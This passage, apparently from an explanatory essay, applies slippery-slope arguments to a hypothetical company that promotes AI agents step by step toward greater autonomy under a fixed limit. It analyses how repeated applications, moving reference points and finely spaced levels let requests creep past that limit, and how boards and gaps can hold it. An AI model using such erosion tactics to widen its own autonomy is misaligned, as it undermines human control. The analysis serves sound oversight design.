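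The figures in the third column are too optimistic, because real reviews are rarely independent. If all six rely on the same faulty test, they may be no better than one. Developers may also apply again after a refusal. A review that stops a promotion 90 per cent of the time has about a 65 per cent chance of approving at least one of ten identical applications, so a refusal has to stand until there is new evidence.

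### The last case or a fixed standard

A strict review can still fail if it uses the wrong comparison. *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes an example that Williams borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The forger Han van Meegeren sold paintings as works by Vermeer, and experts kept accepting them even as they got worse, because they compared each new painting with a group of supposed Vermeers that included the earlier forgeries. The experts saw how bad the forgeries were only when they compared the latest ones with genuine Vermeers alone.

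The reviewers who approved any step of less than 30 versions also made the mistake of measuring each request from the last approval. If they had measured from version 0, they would have stopped at version 25 on the five-level scale and at version 20 on the eleven-level scale. The finer scale did damage only when the reference point moved with each approval.

Archard chaired the committee at Britain's fertility regulator that decides which genetic conditions clinics may test embryos for. The law sets a fixed test, which requires a particular risk that the embryo has the abnormality and a significant risk that a person with it will develop a serious disability. The committee considers each condition on its merits, and earlier decisions do not bind it.

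Archard still sees a danger in the committee's memory of its past decisions. Long-serving members decide more consistently, but they may recall approving a closely related condition and feel that the new one deserves the same answer. Members judge whether a disability is "serious" by weighing many considerations together, which reduces this danger by making each condition more likely to be distinct. Memory is less likely to affect how reviewers apply a limit set at version 40, but reviewers who must decide whether an agent is "reliable enough" for promotion are in much the same position as Archard's committee.

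Driving tests show how a fixed standard can work alongside gradual promotion. In places with graduated licensing, new drivers first practise with a supervisor, then drive alone under restrictions, and later get a full licence. Examiners compare each learner with the same requirements, not with the weakest learner who recently passed. However, every learner is expected to get a full licence eventually. The company wants its agents to stop partway up the scale, so it also needs reviewers who can refuse to promote an agent that has passed every review so far.

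### Marking one boundary as the limit

A scale with eleven levels has ten boundaries, and if they all look alike, the one at version 40 will seem no more important than the one at 30. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, by the philosopher David Enoch, argues that slippery slope arguments rely on our imperfect ability to make distinctions and act on them. Enoch adds that we are also imperfect at telling which distinctions we are good at keeping, so the same reasoning can be used against slippery slope arguments themselves. This gives the company a reason not to assume that its reviewers will recognise the important boundary when they reach it.

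The company can mark that boundary in advance. A team leader might approve promotions up to version 40, while anything higher needs the board's consent and evidence that the original reasons for the limit no longer apply. The board could also require a supermajority, which Rizzo and Whitman list among the ways of coping with slippery slopes. Such a rule works best if the company makes it before the people who apply it get used to version 40 and start to think of version 50 as normal.

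The levels also don't have to be evenly spaced. The company could allow versions 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, with none between 40 and 100. Agents would still gain autonomy in small steps up to the limit, but the first request beyond it would be for 120 more unapproved actions a day, too many to call minor. SAE's ban on fractional levels has a similar effect, since a carmaker cannot approach Level 3 through an official Level 2.5.

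If reviews are less strict for smaller steps, this gap lowers the chance that an agent gets past the limit at all from 91 per cent, with eleven even levels, to 46 per cent. But an agent that does get past it goes straight to version 100. If all reviews are equally strict, the gap has no benefit to offset that risk, and even steps are safer. The developers could also ask the company to add a level at version 50, arguing that the gap is too wide for their current agents. The company therefore has to treat a request for a new level above the limit as a request to move the limit, and send it to the board.
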